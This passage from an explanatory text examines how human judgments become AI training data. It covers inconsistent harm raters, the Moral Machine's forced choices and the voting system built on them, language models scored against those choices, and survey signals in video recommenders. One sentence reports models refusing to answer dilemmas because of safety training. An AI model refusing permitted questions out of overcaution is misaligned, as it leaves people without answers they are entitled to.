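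Some scores may be slips. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues describe include a score of exactly 50, even though raters couldn't see the number they were choosing. If the slider started in the middle, some people may never have moved it. The team responds to the general charge of carelessness by saying that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, and that the inconsistencies vary with content and wording. Carelessness therefore doesn't fully explain the inconsistencies, but it could still explain individual cases.

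### Do inconsistent raters change the verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency biases the overall result. For this they used a different measure, which divides the variance of a rater's scores within a theme, such as child harm or privacy, by the variance of random groups of the same rater's scores. A ratio near zero means the rater scored prompts on the same theme alike, and a ratio near one means the theme made little difference.

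On average, the half of PluriHarms raters with lower ratios scored prompts 13 points more harmful than the other half did. The team concludes that inconsistent raters are more permissive, so giving everyone equal weight makes the results too lenient.

But raters who make careful distinctions can look inconsistent by this ratio. Suppose a theme has five prompts of increasing severity. One rater scores them 95, 100, 100, 95 and 100, while another scores them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The variances are 6 and 800. If random groups of either rater's scores have a variance of 1,000, the ratios are 0.006 and 0.8. The first rater looks very consistent and the second looks almost random, although the second put the prompts in exactly the right order. Strict raters whose scores cluster near 100 will tend to look consistent for the same reason, which could explain at least part of the 13-point gap.

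The 13 points are the difference between the more and less consistent halves of the raters, so removing the less consistent half would raise the average by only about 6.6 points. The paper's abstract instead describes the 13 points as the effect of removing inconsistent raters.

The team reports that filtering out inconsistent raters also flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They simulated a small rater pool by repeatedly drawing five raters, and used a score of 50 as the threshold for harm. Their appendix lists 17 prompts whose verdict changed when only the more consistent half of the raters took part, and 11 when only the less consistent half did, but it does not show how these counts produce 18.6%. A flipped verdict also doesn't show that the original was wrong, so a developer who used this filter might think she was removing noise when she was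 making the standard stricter.

It isn't clear that recruiting different people would help, because age, income, politics and the other traits the team examined predicted almost none of the variation in the ratio. The team didn't train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they leave open whether filtering or reweighting would improve one.

### Can a better noise model fix it?

Some researchers would reply that statistical models can already handle inconsistent raters. A reward model can include one term for how strict or erratic each rater is and another for how hard each item is to judge. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models could account for many inconsistencies, and that if a rater chooses A over B three times out of four, it can be reasonable to treat this as a weak preference for A.

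They object that different causes need different remedies. A developer should discard or downweight non-attitudes, reword questions that produce unstable answers, and fix a confusing interface, and none of these is the same as adding a noise term. They add that standard noise models work poorly for errors that lean in one direction, citing the link between inconsistency and permissiveness.

The second argument is less convincing. A term for each rater's strictness could account for a permissive group of raters, and comparisons avoid that problem altogether, but wording effects are harder to correct statistically. If every rater had seen the reactor request in the same words, the data would not have shown that other words lowered the average by 15 points. A developer can measure that effect only by collecting ratings under more than one wording.

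### Repeat, wording and order checks

The simplest check is to ask raters to judge some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that raters don't answer from memory. On a job with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to the $5,000 bill.

They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is only practical for raters who judge many items. With 5% of items repeated, someone who judges 50 items would see only two or three repeats, too few to estimate that person's consistency well.

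To test whether wording affects the labels, a developer can write two equivalent versions of some items and show each to different raters. A difference between the average scores suggests that the wording affects raters in general, while differences between one person's scores also include random variation. When raters compare two answers, the developer can show the same pair in both orders to see whether they favour whichever comes first. Kern and colleagues recommend mixing several task layouts so that the labels don't all depend on one design.

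These checks can't catch a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", because her answers will be consistent. To find such differences, developers can interview raters about how they understood the question, or test whether particular items work differently for different groups. More specific questions can also help, such as separate questions about whether an answer is accurate, complete and clear. With an "unsure" option, people who have no opinion don't have to make one up.

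### Strain as a possible shared bias

Working conditions could also influence raters' judgments. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that long exposure to distressing material might make raters favour answers that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation. Raters with the same workload might develop the same bias, so their agreement would not show that their judgments were sound.

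Like any shared bias, such a drift would remain after averaging. In their model, if 20% of judgments come from people under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a validating answer, the overall share choosing that answer rises by 3 points. A rise from 50% to 53% gives the validating answer a score advantage of 0.12. In the idealised training run described earlier, with β = 10, a model that initially gave each kind of answer half the time would end up giving the validating one 77% of the time.

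These percentages are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report no data. The evidence of psychological strain they cite comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, not from people ranking chatbot answers. They offer five testable predictions and plan a pilot study measuring emotional style in publicly available models, but the pilot would test only whether their measurements work. Their most direct prediction is that raters increasingly prefer validating answers as they see more distressing content. Testing it would require records of individual raters' work, which AI companies and their contractors keep private.

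## The Moral Machine: forced choices from millions of volunteers

The answers a question allows can matter as much as its wording. In June 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should save when it could not save everyone. Each question allowed only two answers. Some of these researchers later used the responses to build a system that makes such choices automatically.

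### The website and its dilemmas

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a typical dilemma. A self-driving car's brakes fail. If it stays on course, it will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it will kill its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Visitors saw drawings of the two outcomes under the question "What should the self-driving car do?" and clicked on one. They could open a written description, but they could not answer that the car should ignore who the people were.

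Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other 12 tested six factors, two each for sex, age, fitness, social status, species (human or pet) and the number of lives. The software also randomly varied whether the car had to swerve to save a group, whether its potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. At the end, visitors saw a summary of their choices that they could share on social networks. By December 2017, about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.6 million choices.

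### What visitors preferred

Because the software varied the other traits at random, the effect of any one trait is easy to estimate. For age, Awad and colleagues took the share of cases in which visitors spared young characters and subtracted the share in which they spared elderly ones. This difference, called the average marginal component effect, was 0.49. The two shares add up to 100% because someone had to die in every dilemma, so visitors spared the young about 74.5% of the time and the elderly 25.5%. Like a Bradley–Terry score, the figure doesn't show whether most visitors leaned mildly towards the young or some always spared them while the rest ignored age.

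Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people, though less strongly, and were more likely to spare a dog than a criminal.

Almost half a million visitors filled in a survey about themselves, and their personal traits had little effect on their choices. Men and women, conservatives and progressives, and religious and non-religious people all leaned the same way on every factor the dilemmas tested.

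Preferences differed more between countries. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters with similar preferences: a Western one (North America and much of Europe), an Eastern one (including Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Pakistan) and a Southern one (Latin America, France and some places with French ties). The preference for sparing the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a strong preference for sparing women and a weaker preference than the other clusters for sparing humans over pets. Visitors from countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more.

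### Turning the answers into a decision procedure

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used 18,254,285 of these choices to build a system that could decide new dilemmas. The choices came from 1,303,778 visitors, whom the paper calls voters.

They first fitted a separate preference model for each voter. The model describes an outcome with 23 numbers, such as how many girls or male executives are involved and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Each number has a weight, and the weighted numbers add up to a score. The probability that the voter prefers one outcome to another depends on the gap between their scores:

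P(A preferred to B) = Φ(score of A − score of B)

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the gap into a probability, as the exponential formula does in the Bradley–Terry model. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 1 gives 84%.

The team then averaged the 1.3 million sets of weights. In a new dilemma, the car would use the average weights to score every available outcome and choose the one with the highest score. The team did the averaging in advance because a car with failed brakes would not have time to run 1.3 million models.

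The team tested how much is lost by averaging by comparing the average model's choices with the results of a Borda count vote among the individual models of a random sample of voters. The two agreed in 98.2% of test dilemmas with two outcomes and 95.1% of those with ten. These figures show that the average model is a good substitute for the individual models. They don't measure how accurately the system predicts what people want, because the individual models could themselves be wrong.

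Each voter's model was based on only about 14 choices on average, so many different sets of 23 weights would fit a typical voter's answers equally well. The team also simulated voters whose true preferences it knew. With 20 simulated voters making 30 comparisons each, the fitted models picked the right winner 84.3% of the time, and with 40 voters they did so 89.3% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise to cancel out across more than a million voters, which is plausible for random errors but not for errors that many voters share.

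### What the averaging assumes

The method assumes each trait adds a fixed amount to the score, whatever the other traits are, so it can't represent a voter who thinks age should matter only when everyone is crossing legally. The team chose this simple form partly because it made fitting millions of models practical.

Averaging the weights also gives more influence to voters who answer consistently. Suppose 70 voters lean towards outcome B, with a score gap of 1, and 30 strongly favour outcome A, with a gap of 3.

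| | Score of A minus score of B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 70 voters | −1 | 16% |
| 30 voters | +3 | 99.9% |
| Average model | +0.2 | 58% |
| Vote by all 100 | – | 41% |

B would win a vote by 59% to 41%, but the average model favors A. This might be reasonable if the 30 cared more, but the large gaps in the model are estimated from how predictable people's choices are. Someone who always applies a simple rule gets larger weights than someone who thinks hard about each case and finds many close. The 98.2% agreement suggests such reversals were rare in the Moral Machine data.

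Finally, a single average model represents voters who may be divided. Noothigattu and colleagues describe an electorate in which half the voters rank five outcomes A, D, E, B, C and the other half rank them B, C, A, D, E. The Borda count selects A. If D and E are no longer available, it selects B, although no voter has changed how they rank A against B. The average model can't reverse itself like this, because each outcome's score stays the same whatever else is available. The team also proves that all the common voting rules accept the same winner when applied to the average model. This consistency is useful in a car, but it comes from the averaging and doesn't mean that the voters agree. The team suggests that several models, each covering part of the electorate, might be more accurate than one.

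### Adding a third option

Bigman and Gray (2020) objected in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the Moral Machine could hardly detect a preference for equality, because asking whether a car should kill men or women assumes that it should treat them differently.

They tested this on 2,352 adults in the United States and Britain, using samples built to resemble each country in age, sex and ethnicity. Everyone answered eight questions about how to program self-driving cars, and each question was about a single trait. Of these people, 1,129 were picked at random and had to choose which group the car should save. The other 1,223 could also choose to have the car treat both groups' lives equally.

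The forced answers closely matched the Moral Machine's results. When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved women, but when equal treatment was also an option, 97.9% chose it. About 80% wanted children and elderly people treated equally. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad and colleagues argued that visitors who wanted the car to ignore age could have ignored it in their own choices. If millions had done so, the estimated effect of age would have been close to zero.

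Bigman and Gray's own figures weaken this argument. The third option was assigned at random, so nearly everyone in the forced group would presumably also have chosen equal treatment of men and women if offered it. If they had ignored sex when forced to choose, about half would have saved women, not 87.7%. People who think that sex shouldn't matter apparently still use it when a question gives them no other basis for choosing. The Moral Machine's dilemmas usually gave visitors another basis, which may be why sex had only a weak effect there.

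The reply's objection to the survey's wording is stronger. The first two options in Bigman and Gray's survey mentioned killing, but the third did not. Awad and colleagues point out that the third could equally have told the car to "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. In a second study, with 843 Americans, the third option said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% now wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

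Awad and colleagues note that, on half the questions, support for equality was at least 16 percentage points lower than in the first study. Some of that drop may reflect the different sample, because these participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

In a third study, 993 people chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of lives at stake, while the other's also depended on personal traits such as age and sex. The first car received 89.9% of the votes.

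The Moral Machine's team also had unpublished data from sliders that visitors could adjust after their 13 dilemmas. Each trait had its own slider, and the midpoint meant equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the most common answer for sex, fitness and social status was equal treatment. But most wanted the car to favour humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally.

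The slider results therefore support Bigman and Gray on social status, where visitors' choices had favoured executives over homeless people but visitors said they preferred equality. On age, the two methods still disagree. Neither method is neutral, since each slider started at a position based on the visitor's earlier forced choices, and the survey offered the appealing phrase "treat equally". Some people may have had no settled view about age and formed one to fit the question.

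A developer who trains a system on forced choices loses the information a third option would have provided. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) describes a medical parallel in which language models chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. The original models never expressed indecision, but after training on a small set of human decisions, they gave indecisive answers in a substantial fraction of cases.

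### Can visitors speak for their countries?

The sample also raises doubts about the results, because visitors found the website themselves. Most of those who gave their details were men in their 20s or 30s who had been to college. Only 27% were women. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that policymakers should not treat the results as conclusive evidence of what societies want, though they suggest that their visitors resemble the people likely to buy self-driving cars first.

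"The Moral Machine Experiment" reweighted the American answers to match the population on sex, age, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, apart from a very weak preference about passengers and pedestrians. But as with the vaccine surveys, weighting can't correct for differences within those groups between people who visited the site and people who didn't.

The team also argues that the results fit what researchers already know about cultures. Countries culturally closer to the United States had Moral Machine preferences more similar to American ones, with a correlation of 0.49. This supports comparisons between countries, where a shared bias can cancel out, more than it supports the estimates for any one country.

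Bigman and Gray's forced-choice group provides better evidence about the overall levels. Their samples were far more balanced than the website's visitors but showed the same pattern of preferences. So in the United States and Britain, the lack of a third option probably distorted the results more than self-selection did. There is no similar check for the other countries, some of which had barely 100 respondents.

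Averaging all voters equally also makes a country's influence depend on how many of its people visited the website. Countries in the cluster analysis had from 101 to 448,125 respondents each. A global average therefore mostly reflects the countries where the website was popular, even if each country's visitors perfectly represent its population.

### Should a majority decide?

Even a perfectly representative poll would not settle whether a car should follow public opinion. Noothigattu and colleagues argue that a society's combined judgment is a reasonable approximation, because ethicists have failed for centuries to agree on principles and a car needs an answer now. They add that combining many people's views could produce better decisions than any one person's, because individual moral mistakes would cancel out.

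Averaging removes only the mistakes that people don't share. Most visitors who used the sliders wanted the car to treat people of high and low status equally, yet their combined choices favoured people of high status. By the visitors' own standard this was a mistake, and averaging preserved it. Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the website had made people choose between Black and white victims. The results might have revealed a racial bias, but few people would conclude that cars should act on it.

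Governments may also rule out what a majority prefers. In 2017, a German government commission on automated driving proposed rules that prohibit cars from choosing victims by personal features such as age. This conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine data, to spare the young. Awad and colleagues don't think public opinion should necessarily be the "primary arbiter" of ethical policy. They argue for measuring it because people won't buy self-driving cars or tolerate them on the roads if they find the rules unacceptable, and because a government that gives children no priority should expect a backlash when a car kills one.

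*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) criticises the step from describing opinion to acting on it. Awad had said that the experiment's purpose was purely descriptive, but he and two of his colleagues also helped write the proposal to automate decisions. However, under that proposal the car would use the vote only if every technical way of avoiding the crash had failed and the law had not settled the matter, and developers could add ethical principles over time. A German car could therefore follow the ban on considering age and leave only the remaining questions to the voters.

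Some of those questions may be the wrong ones, because the website's dilemmas state exactly who will die, whereas a real car would have to estimate the chances of different injuries to people it might misidentify. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that their features leave out probabilities and degrees of harm. They also describe a smaller project with a Pittsburgh charity, in which a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees voted on where to send donated food. Many made as many as 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy. These voters knew the work and would be affected by the results, so their votes are easier to defend as a basis for decisions.

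### Testing language models against the answers

Researchers now use the Moral Machine results to test language models. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) gave up to 10,000 dilemmas to 75 model versions, most of them released in 2024 or 2025. It calculated the same nine effects for each model as for the human visitors, then measured the distance between the two sets of numbers. Larger models were closer to the human average, but a tenfold increase in size reduced the distance by only about 21%, so halving it would take a model about a thousand times as large. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially the smaller ones.

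Takemoto describes this as progress in moral judgment, while acknowledging that the human data are mostly Western and don't represent a universal standard. The forced choice also causes a problem for the test, because a model that ignored age but otherwise matched the visitors would be at a distance of 0.49 from them. For comparison, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) measured GPT-4o's total distance at 0.85 in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*. The test would therefore penalise a model heavily for following the German rule on age, or for giving the answer that about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose.

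*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes an experiment that trained agents to follow either "rational" or "moral" preferences and compared their answers with the human ones. In initial tests, the models frequently refused to answer because of their safety training. Refusing may be a sensible response to some of these dilemmas, but it can't earn credit on a test that requires a choice between two outcomes.

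Matching the preferences of individual countries is harder than matching the global average. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) cites a test of 19 language models in 107 languages, in which most models agreed only weakly with each country's preferences. The paper proposes a way to steer a model towards a culture's preferences without retraining it.

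Telling a model to answer as a particular kind of person can also exaggerate the differences between people. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, all since superseded, 14 personas, such as a man, a very religious person or a progressive. Political personas changed GPT-4o's choices the most. It favoured people of high social status when answering as a conservative and people of low status when answering as a progressive. Real conservatives and progressives who visited the Moral Machine made very similar choices, and both favoured people of high status.

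## Facebook Reels: survey answers that train a video recommender

Unlike visitors to the Moral Machine, people who open a video feed come to watch videos rather than to give their opinions, so a platform learns what they like mostly by recording what they do. Facebook Reels, a feed of short videos, also asks some viewers about a video they have just seen and uses the answers to decide what to recommend.

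### Why platforms ask

A feed's ranking software usually predicts how likely a user is to take actions such as liking a video, sharing it or watching it for a long time. Platforms call these actions engagement. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and puts the videos with the highest totals first.

Ranking by engagement keeps people on a platform. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) combines public evidence with the views of a workshop that included staff from seven large platforms. It describes a 2020 experiment in which some users got a roughly chronological feed. Over three months, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram.

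But people also engage with things they don't value. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows attract more engagement "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Likes are also ambiguous, since someone who likes a photo of a singer at an awards show may like the singer, the show or the dress. *SAQRec* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the Chinese video app Kuaishou, notes that questionnaires record dissatisfaction as well as satisfaction, which likes can't do.

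Surveys also let the platform choose whom to ask. A small fraction of users often leaves most of the likes and comments, but a survey can go to a random sample of viewers. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they already used surveys about individual items.

### Two earlier attempts

In 2020, Facebook asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. The New York Times' *Roiled by Election, Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* describes how a team trained a model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world" and demoted those posts in people's feeds. The first version made objectionable posts less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. The team then tried demoting more posts, but each one less strongly. Facebook approved this second version, which left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but didn't reduce visits.

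The loss of visits might not have lasted. Cunningham and colleagues describe another Facebook experiment that removed some of the ranking's quality measures for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others, with about 0.4% more views of posts, but after two years they were less active. Watch time on YouTube fell by 0.5% in the three weeks after the company demoted tabloid-style videos, then recovered within three months. A company that relies on short tests may therefore reject a change that would have helped it in the long run.

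Facebook may also have had a practical reason for choosing its question. Former employees have claimed that the company picked "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial change. If the former employees are right, users' answers were genuine, but Facebook chose the question because it produced the results the company wanted.

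Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, tried to predict people's feelings from the video itself. About 400 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk watched short clips without sound. In one task, they were given a list of 27 emotions and picked the ones a clip made them feel. In another, they watched two clips and chose the more pleasant one. The team trained models to give each clip a pleasantness score, using the same formula that trains an RLHF reward model. The best model picked the clip that workers found more pleasant in 86.7% of pairs that were not in its training data.

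That figure is weak evidence of how well the model would predict one person's taste. The team kept a pair only if at least eight of nine workers agreed, so the test contained no close or divisive comparisons. The instructions also asked workers which clip other workers would find more pleasant, and told them to use their own opinion if unsure. The score therefore describes shared taste, but a recommender has to predict how one viewer's taste differs from another's. Mazeika and colleagues discourage using their data in real products, partly because their workers, who were mostly American, don't represent other cultures.

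### From a survey answer to a ranking

Facebook's current system learns from the people who use the feed. Meta described it in a January 2026 engineering post and calls its model UTIS, short for User True Interest Survey.

Facebook picks some viewing sessions at random and asks the user one question about a video they have just watched: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Users answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Facebook collects thousands of answers a day and weights them, because people who skip the survey may differ from those who answer it.

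Next, Meta reduces the five possible answers to two, called yes and no here. This makes the answers easier to model and removes some noise, but it also discards information about how well a video matched, much as Anthropic discarded the strength of its workers' preferences. Meta doesn't say in its post how it divides the answers, so a 3 might count as a yes, a no or neither.

Meta then trains a small model to predict the yes-or-no answer. Thousands of answers a day are far fewer than the likes and views that train the main ranking model, and probably too few for a large model to learn much about individual users. So the small model takes the main model's predictions as inputs, along with some other information about the user and the video. It mainly has to learn which combinations of predicted actions go with a yes. For example, it might learn that people who are likely to watch a video to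 the end but unlikely to share it or follow its creator often say it didn't match their interests.

This design lets a few answers influence recommendations for everyone, including people who have never seen a survey. But it also makes the model rely largely on engagement to infer a user's interests. If two videos have the same predicted likes, shares and watch time, the model can distinguish them only using the additional information.

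Finally, the formula that ranks the last set of candidates includes the predicted answer as another term, though it still relies on engagement. Videos with a high predicted match get a "modest boost", and those with a low predicted match move down. An earlier stage, which picks candidates from all available videos, also uses the predictions to revise its profile of each user's interests.

The post words the question in two ways, asking "to what extent" a video matches the user's interests in one place and "how well" it does in another. Readers can't tell whether all the post's figures come from the same wording. Most people would probably answer both versions alike because the difference is small, but in the tweet-labelling experiments, layout changes that looked equally harmless moved the share of hate speech labels by several percentage points.

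A larger uncertainty is what users take "interests" to mean. Meta says its research found that a good match depends on sound, production style, mood and motivation as well as topic. Someone who loves fishing might say yes to a dull fishing video because of its topic, or no because it is dull. Both wordings leave out whether the video was accurate and whether the user was glad to have watched it.

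### How accurate the predictions are

Before UTIS, Facebook used rules of thumb based on users' behaviour to guess which videos matched their interests. Meta compared the predictions of both UTIS and the older rules with users' survey answers. Precision is the share of predicted matches that users confirmed, recall is the share of real matches that the method predicted, and accuracy is the share of all predictions that were right.

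| | Old rules | UTIS |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |

The post doesn't report how often users answered yes, but the three figures in each column imply a rate of about 39%. A rule that predicted "no match" for every video would be useless for finding videos, but it would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rules.

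By the same arithmetic, users would say that about 393 out of 1,000 videos matched their interests. The old rules would pick out 369 videos, and users would confirm 178 of them. UTIS would pick out 411, and users would confirm 260. UTIS would therefore find 82 more matching videos than the old rules, but it would still miss 133, and users would say that more than a third of the videos it selected didn't match.

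These counts imply a correlation between prediction and answer of about 0.41, up from 0.14. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its models' predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with survey answers. The comparison is rough, since platforms ask different questions and Meta's figure is for yes-or-no answers, but UTIS appears to do fairly well at a difficult task.

Meta also ran A/B tests, in which some users got the new ranking and others kept the old one. Across more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Violations of the platform's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta says users also saw more niche videos and fewer that were merely popular.

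These are all Meta's own figures, and the post doesn't give margins of error or say how long the tests ran. The rise in high ratings shows that the model's predictions carried over to real answers, which a rise in the model's own scores would not show. But Meta trained the model to predict answers to this kind of question, so a working model should raise these ratings even if the question doesn't capture what users value.

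### Predicting who will answer

Facebook picks sessions at random, which removes bias in whom it asks, but users still decide whether to answer. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes how TikTok handles this second source of bias in a similar system.

TikTok shows surveys on fewer than one in ten thousand video views. One survey asks whether the user liked the video. Another asks whether it is suitable for the platform, and if the user says no or "only for 18+", a second screen asks why, with options such as sexual, violent, hateful or disgusting content. A model learns to predict each answer, and TikTok adds the predictions to its ranking formula alongside those for likes and shares.

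A second model predicts whether a user who sees a survey will submit an answer. One of its most useful inputs is how many surveys the person has completed before. TikTok then weights each answer by one divided by this probability. If someone had a one in twenty chance of answering, their answer counts twenty times, so that it also represents nineteen similar people who ignored the survey.

Platforms have an advantage over pollsters because they know more about the people who don't answer. TikTok knows what these users have watched, liked and reported, while the pollsters who measured vaccine uptake knew little about the people who ignored them. Among the quarter of users least likely to answer, the weighting improved TikTok's predictions of dislike. Given one video that a user disliked and one that the user didn't, the original model gave the disliked video the higher score 71% of the time,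 compared with 86% for the weighted model.

But the test could include reluctant users only if they answered. As with the vaccine surveys, weighting can't recover the opinions of people who stay silent because of what they think, such as users who hate a video and swipe past both it and the survey. The same problem affects one of TikTok's live results. The share of answers in which users called a video sexual fell by 1.44% in ordinary survey results and by 3.9% after TikTok reweighted them. Yu and colleagues take the larger fall as evidence that the method works, but the reweighting uses the same model of who answers as the training, so an error in that model would affect both.

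Surveys are so rare that TikTok also trains on guessed answers. A "teacher" model uses what a user did after watching a video, such as liking or reporting it, to estimate how they would have answered a survey that never appeared. TikTok then trains a "student" model on the confident guesses as well as the real answers. In a live test, this reduced dislikes by 2.27% and reports by 1.47%, and raised long-term retention by 0.01%. But it also makes the survey data less independent of behaviour, because many of the answers are now inferred from behaviour, which TikTok had found to be an incomplete guide to opinion when it started asking questions.

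Weighting also cannot fix careless answers. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some users may answer at random. That seems likely in a feed, where a survey interrupts what the user was doing and any answer dismisses the survey.

### Choosing a question that predicts return visits

A platform also has to decide what to ask. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), all at Meta, chose to ask users how likely they are to return to the platform "to view more posts like this", because the answers predict whether users come back.

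The team tested the survey question against two others on a large platform's video feed in 18 countries. They first trained a model to predict who would watch videos again the next day, using each user's activity from the past month and from that day, along with details of the video. They then added the user's answer to one survey question and measured how much the predictions improved.

| Information added to the model | Survey answers | Correct predictions |
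|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.0% |
| Likely to return for more posts like this | 63,708 | 83.0% |
| Video was worth the user's time | 76,263 | 78.0% |
| Video matched the user's interests | 58,872 | 78.2% |

Only the question about returning produced a statistically significant gain. That isn't very surprising, since it is the only one that asks about the outcome the model predicts. Some of the gain may also come from differences between users rather than between videos. Someone who opens the app every morning could answer "very likely" after almost any video, and those answers don't help a ranking system select videos for her.

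The platform then trained a model to predict the answers, and used it to boost videos with a high predicted chance of a "likely" answer and demote those with a low one. It set the boost threshold so that about 80% of the boosted predictions would be right. The target for demotions was only 60%, so about two in five demoted videos would be ones that users said they would come back for.

In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.030, with a margin of error of 0.026. Bakhshi and colleagues call this change a percentage in one place and percentage points in another. If it is a percentage, users opened the app three more times for every 10,000 visits. On the same scale, reported content fell by 1.36 and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6, so users seem to have liked the new selection better.

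Choosing survey questions by how well they predict return visits changes what "preference" means. Suppose a man watches clips of street fights every night and wishes he didn't. In a survey, he can honestly answer that he is "very likely" to return for more and that the clip was "not at all" worth his time. The first answer better predicts what he will do tomorrow, so a company that selects questions this way will keep the one about returning and drop the other. Its survey will then no longer record that he disapproves of his habit.

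The two measures overlap. Users who gave a type of content high marks on the return question also tended to say that it was worth their time, with a correlation of 0.63. Returning to a platform is also some evidence of valuing it, and survey answers that predict nothing might just be noise. But with a correlation of 0.63, the two measures can still differ considerably, and the choice of question matters most for people who regret their habits. Bakhshi and colleagues accept that next-day visits and a two-week test don't establish longer-run value to users.

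Meta trains UTIS on answers to the question about interests. In this study those answers added almost nothing to predictions of next-day return, yet Meta reports that UTIS improved retention. Both results could be correct, because one answer about one video may reveal little about whether a person will come back tomorrow, while a feed of slightly better videos could still bring more people back. The question's failure to predict return may even be an advantage, if it measures something that visits don't. But Meta judged each use of UTIS partly by retention, so a version that pleased users but reduced their visits might have had the same trouble as Facebook's first "bad for the world" model.

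### What platforms could document

Cunningham and colleagues write in the abstract of their workshop paper that asking users what they want to see can increase retention further. They are more cautious in the body of the paper, where they write that they know of no clear public evidence on the point. They note there that several platforms reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, though others did not. Later results from TikTok and Meta provide some public evidence, but the companies were testing their own products, and the effects on retention are tiny where the companies report their size.

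The effects on content are better documented. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to the question "Is this post worth your time?" to help rank political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. That result comes from internal documents that later became public.

Survey answers depend on how the question is worded. Workshop participants had often found that asking users whether a post makes them angry gets very different answers from asking whether it would make people angry. They also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, because "worth your time" is a low bar. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" and "good" up to "absolutely outstanding". A company that reduces five answers to yes or no has to allow for the wording, since a cutoff that separates good from bad videos on one question may let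 nearly everything through on another.

There is much less evidence that better answers about individual videos make people happier overall. Changes to ranking usually shift broad measures such as well-being and political polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, too little for most experiments to detect. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change to its feed in 2018 and found no difference in general well-being. Cunningham and colleagues warn against concluding that feeds have no such effects. For example, an experiment on individual users can't show how a new ranking changes what creators make.

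### Ranking by what people say they want

Researchers outside the companies can rarely test a different ranking on a real feed, but they can reorder posts that people have already seen. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The team also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, then mixed the two sets and asked the person about every tweet.

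Tweets selected by Twitter's engagement-based ranking were angrier than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more of them attacked the reader's political opponents or allies. People liked the selected tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked the political ones less than the political tweets in the chronological feed, by 0.18. Engagement therefore predicted what people said they wanted passably in general but poorly for political tweets.

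The team then built a third feed for each person from the same tweets. A tweet scored 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and the ten highest-scoring tweets made up the new feed. This feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's ranking, and less hostility between political groups.

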